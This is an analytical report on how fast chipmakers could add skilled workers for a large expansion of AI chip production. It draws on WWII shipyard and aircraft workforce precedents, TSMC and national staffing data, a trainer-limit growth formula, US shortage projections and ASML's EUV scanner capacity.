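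Women filled 53% of the jobs that the main aircraft contractors added between January 1942 and November 1943, and their share of the contractors' staff rose from 5% to 37%. In private shipyards, women's share of wage earners rose from 0.5% in March 1942 to only about 10% at the end of 1943, so most of the new shipyard workers were men who came from other jobs, often in other parts of the country.

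Some of the growth came from converting existing factories. Carmakers had stopped making cars for civilians, and several built aircraft engines instead. When engine employment peaked, car companies managed half of the branch's workers, according to Levenson. These companies brought experience with mass production, and the engine branch didn't have to train all of its managers and machinists from scratch.

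The government also influenced where people worked and what they were paid. To reduce job-hopping, the War Manpower Commission required workers in essential industries to get certificates of availability before changing jobs. It also steered applicants to the plants that needed them most. In 1942, unions, shipyards and the government agreed on a standard rate of $1.20 an hour for first-class craftsmen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thought wages would otherwise have risen considerably higher.

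Meanwhile, the main aircraft plants lost 17 of every 100 employees to military service in 1942. In November 1943, the government suspended the draft for workers at West Coast aircraft companies, after the companies had warned that they could not supply both planes and men.

Many more people quit. Levenson calculated that for a net gain of 1,000 workers, the main aircraft plants had to hire 1,500 people in 1941 and 2,100 in 1942. The same calculation for private shipyards gives about 1,800 hires in 1941, 2,300 in 1942, and almost 10,000 in 1943, when the yards were hardly growing. People quit partly because towns with large airframe plants didn't have enough homes, buses or shops for the new arrivals, and because women who also ran a household found it hard to work six days a week.

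### How beginners became useful

An apprenticeship in a shipyard trade usually lasted three or four years, and the yards needed workers sooner. They kept their apprentices but also hired "learners", who could become mechanics without the full training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that most learners never became as capable as an all-round mechanic, and it expected many to lose their higher pay after the war. But in June 1943 learners earned slightly more than apprentices, about 86 cents an hour compared with 82.

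Learners could do the work because the yards had split it into simpler jobs. A prewar shipyard welder might work on any part of a ship, in any position, while a wartime welder could spend every shift on the same kind of flat seam, which took only weeks to learn. Yards built large sections of the ship on the ground beside the slipway, where the work was easier to reach, and lifted them into place by crane. Airframe plants also broke jobs down until, according to Levenson, inexperienced women could do them after very little training.

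Splitting the work this way is only worthwhile if the product stays the same. The Liberty ship, the standard wartime cargo ship, had a plain design with interchangeable parts, and yards delivered about 2,500 by the end of 1944. Aircraft were harder to standardize because the military kept asking for changes. The government therefore bought standard models and sent them to separate modification centers, which adapted them for different theaters of war. These centers employed about 43,000 people at their peak.

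The new workers also needed teachers, so the federal Training Within Industry program gave supervisors a ten-hour course in how to teach a job. They learned to divide the job into steps, demonstrate each step and then watch the learner do it. With this course, a plant could turn a supervisor who knew the work into a passable teacher in about a week. The program trained instructors, who then trained supervisors at many plants, and it reached more than a million supervisors by the end of the war.

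Employers had little financial reason to hold back on hiring. According to Ilzetzki, most aircraft contracts paid the company's audited costs plus a fixed fee for each plane. If a plant hired a thousand people who produced almost nothing for three months, the government covered the cost. Few private companies would normally risk that expense themselves, though a chipmaker might if its chips earned many times what they cost to make.

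### Output per worker and quality

The Liberty ships are a convenient yardstick because yards all over the country built the same ship. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiled the hours for 2,404 of them, which took an average of 604,000 hours each. At 2,000 hours a year, the total is about 730,000 worker-years. The logic fabs for Musk's terawatt would take about 760,000, so this part of the Terafab plan is roughly as large a construction job as almost the whole Liberty program. (The yard hours leave out the people who made the engines and the steel.)

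Four of the 16 yards went on to build ships 291 to 300, and those ships took them 37% as many labor hours each as their first ten. That is about 16% less labor per ship each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built. The average for all 16 yards' first ten ships was 1.31 million hours each, and ships 291 to 300 averaged 384,000, or 29% as many. This second comparison overstates the fall because the four yards that built the later ships were more efficient from the start.

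Much of that fall came after the yards had built more ships than any one site is likely to build fabs. In the same four yards, ships 11 to 20 took only 14% fewer hours than the first ten. TSMC's largest plan for Arizona has twelve plants, some for packaging. Fab crews could improve much sooner at smaller tasks, which repeat far more often. One module, for example, has about 50,000 tool connections.

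Yards differed widely in efficiency even when they built the same standard design. The seven yards that built fewer than a hundred Liberty ships took an average of 1.62 million labor hours for each of their first ten, about 50% more than the nine larger yards. The slowest took 2.35 million. Fabs started in many new places at once would probably show a similar spread, and the worst projects could take more than twice the planned labor.

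It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered experience among the most important causes, but noted that the best yards also had spacious sites, cranes that could lift 80 tons instead of the usual 20, and hulls that were welded throughout rather than partly riveted. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected new records of the yards' investment in equipment. Including them changed his estimates of the rate of learning, so some of the improvement that earlier researchers had attributed to practice probably came from better equipment. He also found evidence that the yards had achieved part of the measured productivity gain by sacrificing quality.

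The best-known quality problem was cracking in welded hulls, which broke a few ships apart. A House subcommittee reported in June 1944 that structural failures had sunk only 5 of 2,570 Liberty ships, or about one in 500. The total may include other welded ships, because the yards hadn't delivered that many Liberties by the end of the year. The loss rate leaves out ships that cracked but stayed afloat. Poor welding was one cause of the cracking, and another was that the steel became brittle in cold water. The United States urgently needed cargo ships and could accept such losses.

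Turnover did less damage than its rate would suggest. Private yards lost 119 workers for every 100 jobs in 1943, so the average stay was about ten months. Thompson (2007) estimated in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* that the yards lost knowledge far more slowly than earlier researchers had thought, and may have lost none. The most likely explanation is that most of the knowledge lay in the layout of the yard, the order of the work and a core of supervisors who stayed, so welders who left took little of it with them.

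In aircraft plants, the monthly weight of airframes produced per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Some of this gain probably came from the shift to large bombers, which need less labor per pound than fighters. The gain was large enough that production kept pace with the schedule in 1944 even as the industry's workforce fell by 14%.

Ilzetzki used these plants to test whether high demand itself makes factories more productive. The military gave more orders to the plants it expected to do well, so he looked at changes in demand that had nothing to do with a particular plant. If the war called for more bombers, for example, all bomber plants would get more orders. For each production line, he measured this demand by the other plants' total output of the same broad type of aircraft. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models.

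When demand rose by 1%, productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) rose by about a third of 1% in the average plant. In plants that were using their capacity heavily at the start of the war, the gain over the following year was 60% to 100% larger. These plants had the most to gain from better methods because they couldn't meet demand by running idle machines or adding shifts. They were more likely to adopt production lines, and within six months of a rise in demand they moved about 10% of their production hours to other firms.

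If the same relation held for very large changes, doubling demand would take only about 60% more labor and capital, because productivity would rise by a quarter, but the data don't support extending the estimate that far. The aircraft plants had also built planes almost by hand before the war, and they could switch to production lines only once. Fabs made that switch decades ago and already run day and night, so the people who operate them have much less room for this kind of improvement. Fab builders probably have more room, since construction crews still assemble a lot of piping and ductwork on site.

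### How far the precedent fits fabs

**Slack in the labor market.** The United States today has no reserve of unemployed people like the one in 1940, and women already make up almost half of its workforce. These differences might not matter much, since about three-quarters of the wartime growth came after the economy was near full employment. But in 1942 the government could close competing industries and restrict job changes. Chipmakers could only offer more money, and they would be bidding against the companies building the data centers and power plants to run their chips. They would not have to compete with the military, though, as wartime employers did. The US armed forces had grown to about eleven million people by 1944, drawn largely from the young men whom shipyards and plants would otherwise have hired.

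Most of the work on the shell and much of the fit-out could be split up as it was in the wartime shipyards. In a workshop, one group can weld straight lengths of pipe all day while another assembles them into racks, and neither group needs a pipefitter's full training. Tool installation is harder to divide because the connections vary from tool to tool and many crews have to work in the same crowded space at once.

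How long the design stays the same also matters. Liberty yards lost much of their advantage when they switched to the more complicated Victory ship. The first five ships of one cargo version averaged 1.1 million labor hours each, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that no number of workers could make up for model changes. TSMC copies its fabs as closely as it can, but it also introduces a new production process every few years. To grow at wartime rates, a program would have to pick one process and keep building fabs for it.

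Aircraft engines and propellers needed very close tolerances and a high share of skilled workers, yet the engine branch grew about as fast as the airframe branch. Precision alone therefore doesn't rule out rapid growth. But engine plants could measure each part and reject the bad ones, and much of the accuracy came from machine tools. A contaminated gas line is harder to find, and it can spoil wafers for weeks before anyone traces the cause. A serious fault in the gas supply can also stop an entire module, whereas a faulty Liberty ship was only one of thousands. With depreciation of $6 billion a year, each month of lost production costs about $500 million. Owners will want experienced people working on the gas lines even when they are hard to get.

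**Experienced trainers.** In the earlier example, 15 months of training in working fabs limits growth to about 32% a year, even though only half of a new module's staff need that training. The aircraft plants grew by about 130% a year, so a typical plant had more newcomers than people with a year's experience. The plants could grow this fast because most newcomers learned one narrow job in a few weeks.

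Oak Ridge shows how such a workforce could run an unfamiliar technical process. Its electromagnetic plant separated uranium isotopes in large numbers of nearly identical machines. The operators were mostly young local women, many just out of high school. Within weeks they learned to watch the dials and adjust the controls, without knowing what the plant was making, and they called a smaller group of engineers and scientists when something went wrong. A fab could perhaps divide its work similarly, with more technicians who each know one procedure and fewer who can repair the whole tool. But a module has many kinds of tools, and the readings that matter are less obvious. The engineers who diagnose process failures would still need years of experience.

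On balance, the wartime record applies well to general construction and prefabrication, partly to technicians, and poorly to experienced tool installers and process engineers. These last two groups were also in shortest supply in Arizona, although they were a small part of the workforce.

### Wartime growth beside the worked example

The required growth in builders depends on how many the industry starts with. At 14% growth, about 21 modules are under construction today, which means 63,000 builders if the average crew is 3,000. The case in which capacity starts to double every year begins with 72,000 builders. The last column gives the shipyards' best performance over any period of the same length.

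| Case | Builders at the start | Builders later | Multiple needed | Best shipyard multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terawatt in 5 years | 63,000 | about 210,000 after 2 years | 3.4 | 6 |
| Tenfold in 10 years | 63,000 | 660,000 after 7 years | 10 | 11 after only 3 years |
| Capacity starts to double every year | 72,000 | 1.6 million after 3 years | 22 | 11 |
| Tenfold in 5 years | 63,000 | 1.15 million after 2 years | 18 | 6 |

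The terawatt case and the slower tenfold expansion need less growth than the shipyards achieved. The other two cases need two to three times as much as the shipyards achieved in the same period. Annual doubling is most demanding at the start, when the industry has to start modules for several years ahead all at once. After that, the number of builders only has to double each year, which the shipyards managed in 1941 and 1942. But the shipyards couldn't sustain that rate in 1943, and the worked example would need 3.1 million builders in year 4.

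The fastest cases look less difficult in absolute numbers than as multiples. The five-year tenfold expansion would have to add about 1.1 million builders in two years, and American shipyards added 1.16 million workers between December 1940 and December 1942. The US labor force is now three times as large as it was then, and the fabs would be spread over several countries, so it should be possible to find enough people who could do construction work if the pay were very high.

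The workforce would be much less experienced, however. Even if nobody had left, only one in six shipyard workers in December 1942 would have been there two years earlier, compared with one in 18 in the five-year tenfold case. Ships were also easier to build, and productivity still varied widely from yard to yard. Crews with so few experienced members could probably put up the shells, but nothing in the wartime record suggests that they could install tools on schedule in hundreds of modules at once.

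In the same case, the operating staff grows more slowly, from 88,000 to 880,000 in five years. That is about 58% a year, well below the growth rate of the aircraft plants, but almost twice what fabs could support with 15 months of training. With the same number of trainees at a time, training would have to take about eight months. The war industries cut training time by more than that, mostly by giving each worker a smaller job to learn.

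## How fast chipmaking and other peacetime industries have added skilled workers

TSMC has enlarged its staff by about 10% a year since 2020. A tenfold expansion over five years would require operating staff to grow by 58% a year. TSMC has never had a reason to hire that fast, so its past growth doesn't show how fast it could hire. The maximum rate depends mostly on how many newcomers each experienced worker can train and how long the training takes.

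### TSMC and the national chip workforces

TSMC grew from 56,831 employees at the end of 2020 to 83,825 at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *TSMC Employees*. TSMC reports 90,557 for 2025. Yearly growth ranged from 4.6% in 2023 to 14.6% in 2021, and at the average rate the staff doubles in about seven and a half years. The trade paper DigiTimes expects more than 100,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, which would be another increase of roughly 10%.

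TSMC can grow at this rate without enormous hiring because few employees leave. Only 2.9% of employees left in 2025, and 5.7% of those in their first year, according to 凤凰网's *台积电发布薪资报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's pay and staffing. TSMC therefore needed to hire about 1,400 people to grow by 1,000 workers, compared with 2,100 in American aircraft plants in 1942.

About 86% of TSMC's staff (79,000 people) work in Taiwan. The company planned to hire 8,000 more there in 2026 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026*). If turnover is again 2.9%, its Taiwanese staff will grow by about 7%.

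National figures are rougher, and each country defines the industry differently. The Chinese numbers below come from the industry's own white papers, and the Korean ones from a forecast by the country's semiconductor association. The American ones come from AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), published by a staffing firm.

| Workforce | Period | Size | Growth per year |
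|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2020 to 2025 | 56,831 to 90,557 | 9.8% |
| China, chip industry | 2017 to 2020 | about 400,000 to 541,000 | 11% |
| South Korea, chip industry | 2021 to 2031 (forecast) | 177,000 to 304,000 | 5.6% |
| United States, chips and electronic components | 2023 to March 2026 | 401,000 to 368,400 | about −3% |

Taiwan's chip industry employs roughly 300,000 people, but estimates vary depending on whether they include chip designers and packaging plants. TSMC's growth is therefore the better guide to how fast the industry's workforce is expanding.

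China's 11% is only slightly higher than TSMC's rate, even though the Chinese government was spending heavily to build up the industry. None of these rates is close to the wartime ones, and none comes from an industry whose products sold for ten times what they cost to make.

### A pipeline and an oil boom

Peacetime construction projects have added workers much faster than chipmakers have, mainly by hiring people who already knew the work. Crews began building the access road and camps for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in April 1974, and the workforce peaked at about 28,000 in the autumn of 1975, about as many as five TSMC modules would need at their peaks. By the usual count, about 70,000 people worked on the pipeline in total, 2.5 times the peak workforce.

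Alaska couldn't have trained so many specialists in 18 months. Many of the welders came through a pipeliners' union local in Tulsa, Oklahoma, attracted by high pay and plenty of overtime. Although the welders were experienced, an audit of the 1975 season found faults in the welds or their X-ray records at nearly 4,000 joints, and crews had to dig up part of the line to inspect and repair it.

The American shale boom is a better test of how fast a whole industry can add workers. According to federal statistics, US oil and gas employment grew by about 162,000, or 40%, between the start of 2007 and the end of 2012. That is just under 6% a year, even though oil was expensive for most of the period and millions of people were out of work.

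Growth was faster where companies were drilling. In the Bakken oil region of North Dakota and Montana, total employment rose by more than a third between 2007 and 2011, and average pay rose by about half. North Dakota had very little unemployment to begin with, so many workers moved there from other states. A single fab site can also grow quickly by drawing workers from elsewhere, but if hundreds of fabs are under construction at once, most of those other places will be short of workers too.

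### The trainer limit

Because fab staff learn mostly from experienced colleagues, the number of possible teachers limits how fast a skilled workforce can grow. Suppose N people have a skill, each can bring on r newcomers during a training period of T months, and nobody leaves. At the end of the period, N × (1 + r) people have the skill and can train the next group. Over a year, the number of skilled people can multiply by at most

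**(1 + r)^(12/T)**

If each experienced worker trains one newcomer at a time (r = 1) and training takes 18 months, the skilled workforce can double every 18 months, a growth rate of 59% a year.

| Trainees per experienced worker (r) | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 107% a year | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 406% | 50% | 31% | 11% |
| 1 | 1,500% | 100% | 59% | 19% |
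| 2 | 8,000% | 200% | 108% | 32% |

The three-month column helps explain the wartime record. When a job takes weeks to learn, teaching hardly limits growth, and employers run out of recruits or equipment first. With a four-year apprenticeship, even two trainees for every experienced worker allow only 32% growth a year.

The same formula gives a result close to the earlier estimate that fabs could support growth of about 32% a year. If there is one trainee for every five employees and only half the staff need the training, r is 0.4. With 15 months of training, the formula then gives growth of 31% a year.

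The formula's limit is too high because it is calculated as if people start teaching on the day they finish their own training. If they first need another 18 months of practice, the annual limit with r = 1 falls from 59% to about 38%. The number of teachers in successive 18-month periods is then 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Turnover matters less, at least at TSMC's rate of 2.9% a year, which lowers the limit from 59% to 54%. If 10% of people leave each year, it falls to 43%.

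The next table compares the growth in operating staff required in each scenario with TSMC's record. It also converts both to trainees per experienced worker, assuming training takes 18 months.

| Case | Growth in operating staff per year | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2020 to 2025 (observed) | 9.8% | 0.15 |
| Terawatt in 10 years | 11% | 0.17 |
| SEMI forecast | 14% | 0.22 |
| TSMC in 2021 (observed) | 14.6% | 0.23 |
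| Terawatt in 5 years | 24% | 0.38 |
| Doubling in 3 years, or tenfold in 10 | 26% | 0.41 |
| Tenfold in 5 years | 58% | 1.0 |
| Capacity doubling every year | 100% | 1.8 |

TSMC has therefore been training roughly one newcomer for every six or seven experienced employees. The ten-year terawatt case needs only slightly more than that, while the cases with growth of 24% to 26% a year need two to three times as many trainees. The five-year tenfold expansion needs one trainee for every experienced employee. TSMC has already come close to that ratio in Arizona, where about half of the early staff came from Taiwan, and it says yields there now match those in Taiwan.

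Doing the same everywhere would be harder. The Arizona fab was copied from one that already worked, and its engineers could call colleagues in Tainan who had solved the same problems. In the tenfold case, every fab would be short of experienced people at once. Teaching also takes time away from production. With one trainee per experienced worker, and assuming each trainee takes up a fifth of that worker's time, the fabs would lose a fifth of their experienced labor, although trainees do some useful work before they finish.

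How fast construction can add skilled workers depends on what they have to learn. *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* (Wiseman, Jay and colleagues, 2024) reports that most American construction apprenticeships take four years and that fewer than 35% of apprentices finish. If one apprentice starts for every qualified worker and only 35% finish, the trade can grow by just 8% a year.

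But fab builders can recruit people who already have a trade. The United States alone has roughly 800,000 electricians, while in the worked example about 63,000 people of all trades build leading-edge modules worldwide. An experienced electrician mainly needs to learn cleanroom rules and how work is done in a fab. If that takes six months and each experienced fab builder trains one recruit at a time, the workforce can grow 16-fold in two years. That is just short of the 18-fold increase the five-year tenfold case requires. The slower cases are well within this limit.

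### The projected American shortage

The strongest claims of a current labor shortage concern the United States. In July 2026, McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education (NNME), a federally funded training network, projected that 127,000 to 157,000 chip jobs could go unfilled by 2030.

The U.S. chip industry would need about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians, according to Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*. The projected supply is 62,000, which leaves a shortage of 127,000, the lower of the analysis's two estimates. Training programs funded by the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law of 2022, would provide about 31,000 workers, according to the analysis. The higher estimate of the shortage exceeds the lower one by almost exactly that number,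 so it probably counts no workers from these programs.

The projection bases demand for workers on more than $390 billion of announced investments that companies expect to bring into production by 2030. The gap appears "if current talent production remains unchanged", according to *157,000 workers short* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, so the projection holds the habits of students and employers roughly constant.

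McKinsey's previous projection, a gap of 59,000 to 146,000 workers by 2029, shows how such a calculation works. Wiseman and colleagues estimated how many people the announced fabs would employ, added replacements for those who leave, and subtracted the graduates likely to join the industry. About 52% of American engineering graduates take engineering jobs, and 3% of those go into chips, or about 1,500 people a year. The model keeps the 3% constant through 2029 and doesn't include pay, so the projected share would be the same even if chipmakers doubled salaries.

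In the 2024 article, the 3% is a share of only the graduates who take engineering jobs, or about 1.6% of all engineering graduates. Reports on the 2026 analysis usually describe it as 3% of all engineering graduates or students, possibly as shorthand for the same figure.

Wiseman and colleagues' estimate that the new fabs need 107,000 workers looks high. They derive it from 2.9 million wafers of new annual capacity, which works out to about 440 jobs per 1,000 wafer starts per month. TSMC's plans for Arizona come to about 80, or up to 260 in the broadest total, which includes suppliers. At 80, the same fabs would employ about 19,000 people. McKinsey may be counting more kinds of jobs or less efficient fabs, but those factors would have to explain a more than fivefold difference. The 2026 analysis may have used other ratios.

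Much of the rest comes from replacing workers who leave. In the 2024 projection, attrition raised the total requirement from 107,000 to 190,000 workers. If that includes people who move from one American fab to another, the projection overstates the shortage, because the industry as a whole hasn't lost them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) made an earlier, smaller projection that is still widely used. It compared the number of students completing relevant courses with new and replacement job openings, and found that 67,000 jobs could go unfilled by 2030. Sources report this gap alongside a need for either 115,000 or 238,000 workers. The gap is 58% of the 115,000, which is the industry's net growth, from 345,000 jobs to 460,000. It is 28% of the 238,000, which probably also includes replacements. The larger figure is cited by Natcast, the nonprofit set up to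 run the US semiconductor research center.

The predicted growth hasn't come so far. American employment in chips and electronic components fell by 8% between 2023 and March 2026, partly because Intel laid off experienced workers. Intel had 85,100 employees at the end of 2025, according to *護國神山將再拿第一* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The forecast could still turn out right, because the employment figure covers a broader category than the association's and most of the new fabs haven't opened yet.

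Fab delays can also shrink a projected gap without anyone being trained. Intel's Ohio site, for example, should now start production in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*. Delaying a fab past 2030 removes its jobs from the projection. If companies postpone a fab because they can't find staff, the number of unfilled jobs falls even though the shortage is real and costly.

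*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, draws on 3,441 American job postings for chip manufacturing from January 2023 to April 2025 and a May 2025 roundtable with companies, trade associations and government agencies. Job postings are good evidence of the skills employers want but not of how many people they need. TSMC and Samsung, which are building some of the largest new fabs, hardly appear in the sample.

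Roundtable participants worried less about a shortage of technicians than about a shortage of people with advanced degrees, because colleges can expand technician courses fairly quickly. Similarly, in the 2026 analysis's survey, 73% of employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technician jobs.

The SEMI Foundation has an interest in showing a large worker gap, because its analysis recommends that the government keep funding programs such as NNME, and SEMI's *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee* (2026) says that the foundation operates NNME's hub. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the engineering shortage is better established than the total gap.

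### How supply responds

TSMC's spending on pay and benefits per employee rose 71%, from NT$2.53 million in 2020 to NT$4.33 million in 2025. Its bonuses for the second quarter of 2026 were more than 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q2 employee bonuses rise more than 50% year-on-year* (2026). High profits explain most of these increases, so they don't show how much TSMC had to pay to attract people. But the higher pay probably helps explain why so few leave.

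American fabs typically pay $127,000 to $187,000, Tom's Hardware reports. In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix have recently offered bonuses alone worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Eastland and Smillie write in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival* that chipmakers in the United States compete for young engineers mainly with better-paid software work. Chipmakers could therefore attract more students by paying more, but this would take years to help because those students would first have to graduate. Doubling the 3% share would eventually add another 1,500 engineers a year. Higher pay would work faster on people who already have most of the skills.

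Short courses train technicians much faster. Rio Salado College in Arizona offers a free 12-week program for people with no background in the field, according to KPBS's *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*. Students learn fab procedures in virtual reality, then spend about 20 hours in a university cleanroom. Only about a dozen people are taking the first public course, but more than 200 colleges and universities work with SEMI on training. If each taught a dozen people four times a year, together they would train 9,600 people a year, about two-thirds of the technicians the 2026 analysis calls for.

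These courses lead to a job interview, but graduates are not yet fully competent. The ten-day course in Arizona costs about $1,100 to $1,600 per planned graduate, while GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, spends about $110,000 per person on an 18-month apprenticeship, mostly because it pays the apprentices a salary (both figures are calculated from Wiseman and colleagues). The difference gives some idea of how much learning remains after a short course. Graduates still need experienced colleagues to teach them, so the courses provide more recruits but do little to raise the limit set by the number of trainers.

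They also need employers who are ready to hire. Karsten and Koslosky write that more than 900 people completed the ten-day course, but many of those surveyed were still looking for work because companies had slowed their hiring. Quinn reports that 70% to 90% of graduates find jobs when colleges time their courses to match hiring.

**Recruits from abroad.** TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are bringing hundreds of experienced engineers and technicians from Taiwan and South Korea to the United States, partly to train Americans. This is the fastest way to start a new site, because they can begin teaching on arrival. The United States could also keep more of the engineers it educates. International students earned six in ten advanced degrees in chip-related fields in 2024, and the 2026 analysis projects that 35% to 40% of master's and doctoral graduates will leave the country. A change in visa rules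 could add engineers sooner than a new university program.

**Transfers from other industries.** Quinn reports that Arizona could close its projected gap of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians by attracting about 5% of the engineers and 2% of the technicians in related industries such as aerospace. Those figures imply that these industries employ about 118,000 engineers and 210,000 technicians there. Losing 5% of their engineers would be a nuisance to the other employers but not a disaster. The newcomers would still need training. In a 2023 government survey, companies said that engineers new to chips typically need one or two more years of it.

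Workers from less advanced fabs would need less training, and they are probably the largest group who could learn leading-edge work quickly. At 7% annual growth, world capacity for 300 mm wafers is about 9.7 million a month in 2026, of which only 1.1 million is leading-edge. If all these fabs needed 80 people per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the less advanced fabs would employ almost 700,000 people and the leading-edge fabs 88,000. Moving one in eight workers from the less advanced fabs would double the leading-edge workforce, but the less advanced fabs would then have to replace them or produce less.

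### One country and the world

The share of people who already make chips differs enormously between countries.

| Country | Chip workers | Labor force (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | about 300,000 | 12 million | 2.5% |
| South Korea | 177,000 (2021) | 28 million | 0.6% |
| United States | 345,000 (2023) | 170 million | 0.2% |
| China | 541,000 (2020) | 750 million | 0.07% |

Taiwan's share is already close to the 3% of the American labor force that worked in shipyards at the wartime peak. If Taiwan supplied all 880,000 operators for a tenfold expansion, they would make up 7% of its labor force. If they were spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and the European Union, they would make up about 0.2% of the combined labor force. The number of workers needed would therefore be a serious problem for Taiwan alone but a minor one for the chipmaking countries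 together.

Experienced workers, by contrast, are harder for the world as a whole to add than for a single country. A country can bring them in from abroad, as the United States has done in Arizona, and a company can build its next fab elsewhere if staff are scarce, but the world can do neither. When a process engineer moves from Tainan to Phoenix, the American shortage shrinks by one, but the number of people worldwide who can teach the process stays the same. If each new site needed 1,000 experienced people, as the first in Arizona did, ten new sites would take 13% of TSMC's staff in Taiwan. Forty would take about half, and the fabs those workers left would have trouble operating.

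Global forecasts of a labor shortage assume far slower growth than an explosive expansion would require. SEMI expects the industry to need about a million additional skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. The usual estimate of the 2021 workforce is about two million, so this would be growth of less than 5% a year. Chipmakers have expanded their workforces twice as fast in peacetime, so the forecast shortage mostly reflects how little training the industry has paid for so far.

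China has over half a million chip workers and graduates a very large number of engineers each year, but export controls keep its fabs from buying EUV scanners, and its companies make few of the most advanced chips. If the controls stay in place, most of the trainers for an expansion of advanced chipmaking will have to come from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

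## Whether labor, tools or capital would run out first

If chipmakers had to finish a large expansion within about five years, they would probably run out of EUV scanners first, then workers, then money to build fabs. Over ten years, the order is much less certain. Scanner production depends on a small number of specialists who take years to train, so part of the scanner shortage would be a labor shortage at ASML and its suppliers.

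### The claim that scanners would take 70 years

Tom's Hardware's analysis of Terafab assumes 100 scanners for each of its 126 logic modules, or 12,600 in all. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion scanners, which print somewhat coarser patterns with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light that passes through a thin layer of water. At that combined rate of 179 a year, supplying 12,600 scanners would take about 70 years.

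These inputs don't fit the number of fabs that companies are building. If each module needs 100 scanners, 179 scanners would equip fewer than two modules a year, but the industry adds five or six leading-edge modules a year, and memory makers buy the same machines.

Part of the gap arises because the calculation leaves out the cheaper DUV scanners that don't use water, which fabs use to print the coarser layers of a chip. ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems, or 327 in total, so the 179 scanners in the calculation exclude 148 of these simpler machines. The total includes 27 used machines (ASML, 2026). At 100 scanners per module, even 327 would equip only three modules a year.

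Most of the error is probably in the figure of 100 scanners. *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives numbers for a better estimate. Patel says that a 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which need EUV. An EUV scanner handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 exposures a year. A module that starts 25,000 wafers a month needs 6 million EUV exposures a year, or about ten EUV scanners. All 70 layers would take 36 scanners if DUV scanners were as slow as EUV scanners, but they are faster, so the real total is lower. A hundred scanners would be enough for a site with about 70,000 WSPM.

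At 36 scanners per module, the 84 modules for a terawatt would need about 3,000 scanners, which ASML would take nine years to sell at its 2025 rate, not 70 years. EUV scanners are the scarcer kind, because the 840 included in that total would take 17 years at the 2025 rate.

Ten EUV scanners per module may still be too many. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, but rated speeds assume a moderate dose of light, and difficult patterns need a higher dose, which slows the scanner. By Patel's count, the world has 250 to 300 EUV scanners, or about six for each of today's 44 leading-edge modules, even if memory fabs had none. But many of those modules run older processes with fewer EUV layers. According to 3DTested, Intel plans at least 15 EUV scanners for its Arizona campus, where Fab 52 alone would need 16 at ten per module. Ten is therefore a reasonable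 figure for new modules, and six is a plausible low one.

Patel's numbers also make the terawatt goal look harder. He estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 61,000 logic wafers, compared with about 25,000 in Bernstein's estimate. A terawatt a year would then need about 200 logic modules rather than 84. His figure for memory is 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, or 170 million for a terawatt. That is close to the corrected 190 million and supports the inference that Bernstein's 15.8 million was a monthly number. Making the logic and memory for a gigawatt a year takes 3.5 EUV scanners. Patel expects about 700 scanners to exist by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if chipmakers used them only for AI.

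### How fast ASML could expand

In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at about 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), these increases would bring EUV capacity to about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML sold 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025, plus four of a newer type called High-NA, so its output of standard EUV scanners should rise by almost half in 2026.

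ASML said in October that even its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand further. Some customers already want to order scanners for 2029 and 2030.

ASML's own forecasts have repeatedly been too low. In October 2025 it promised only that sales in 2026 would be no lower than in 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията, докато AI надпреварата подкрепя търсенето* (2025). A year later it expected 2026 sales to rise by about 36%. Patel's forecast now looks too low as well. In March he thought ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV scanners a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. Under ASML's current plans, it would reach that output by 2028.

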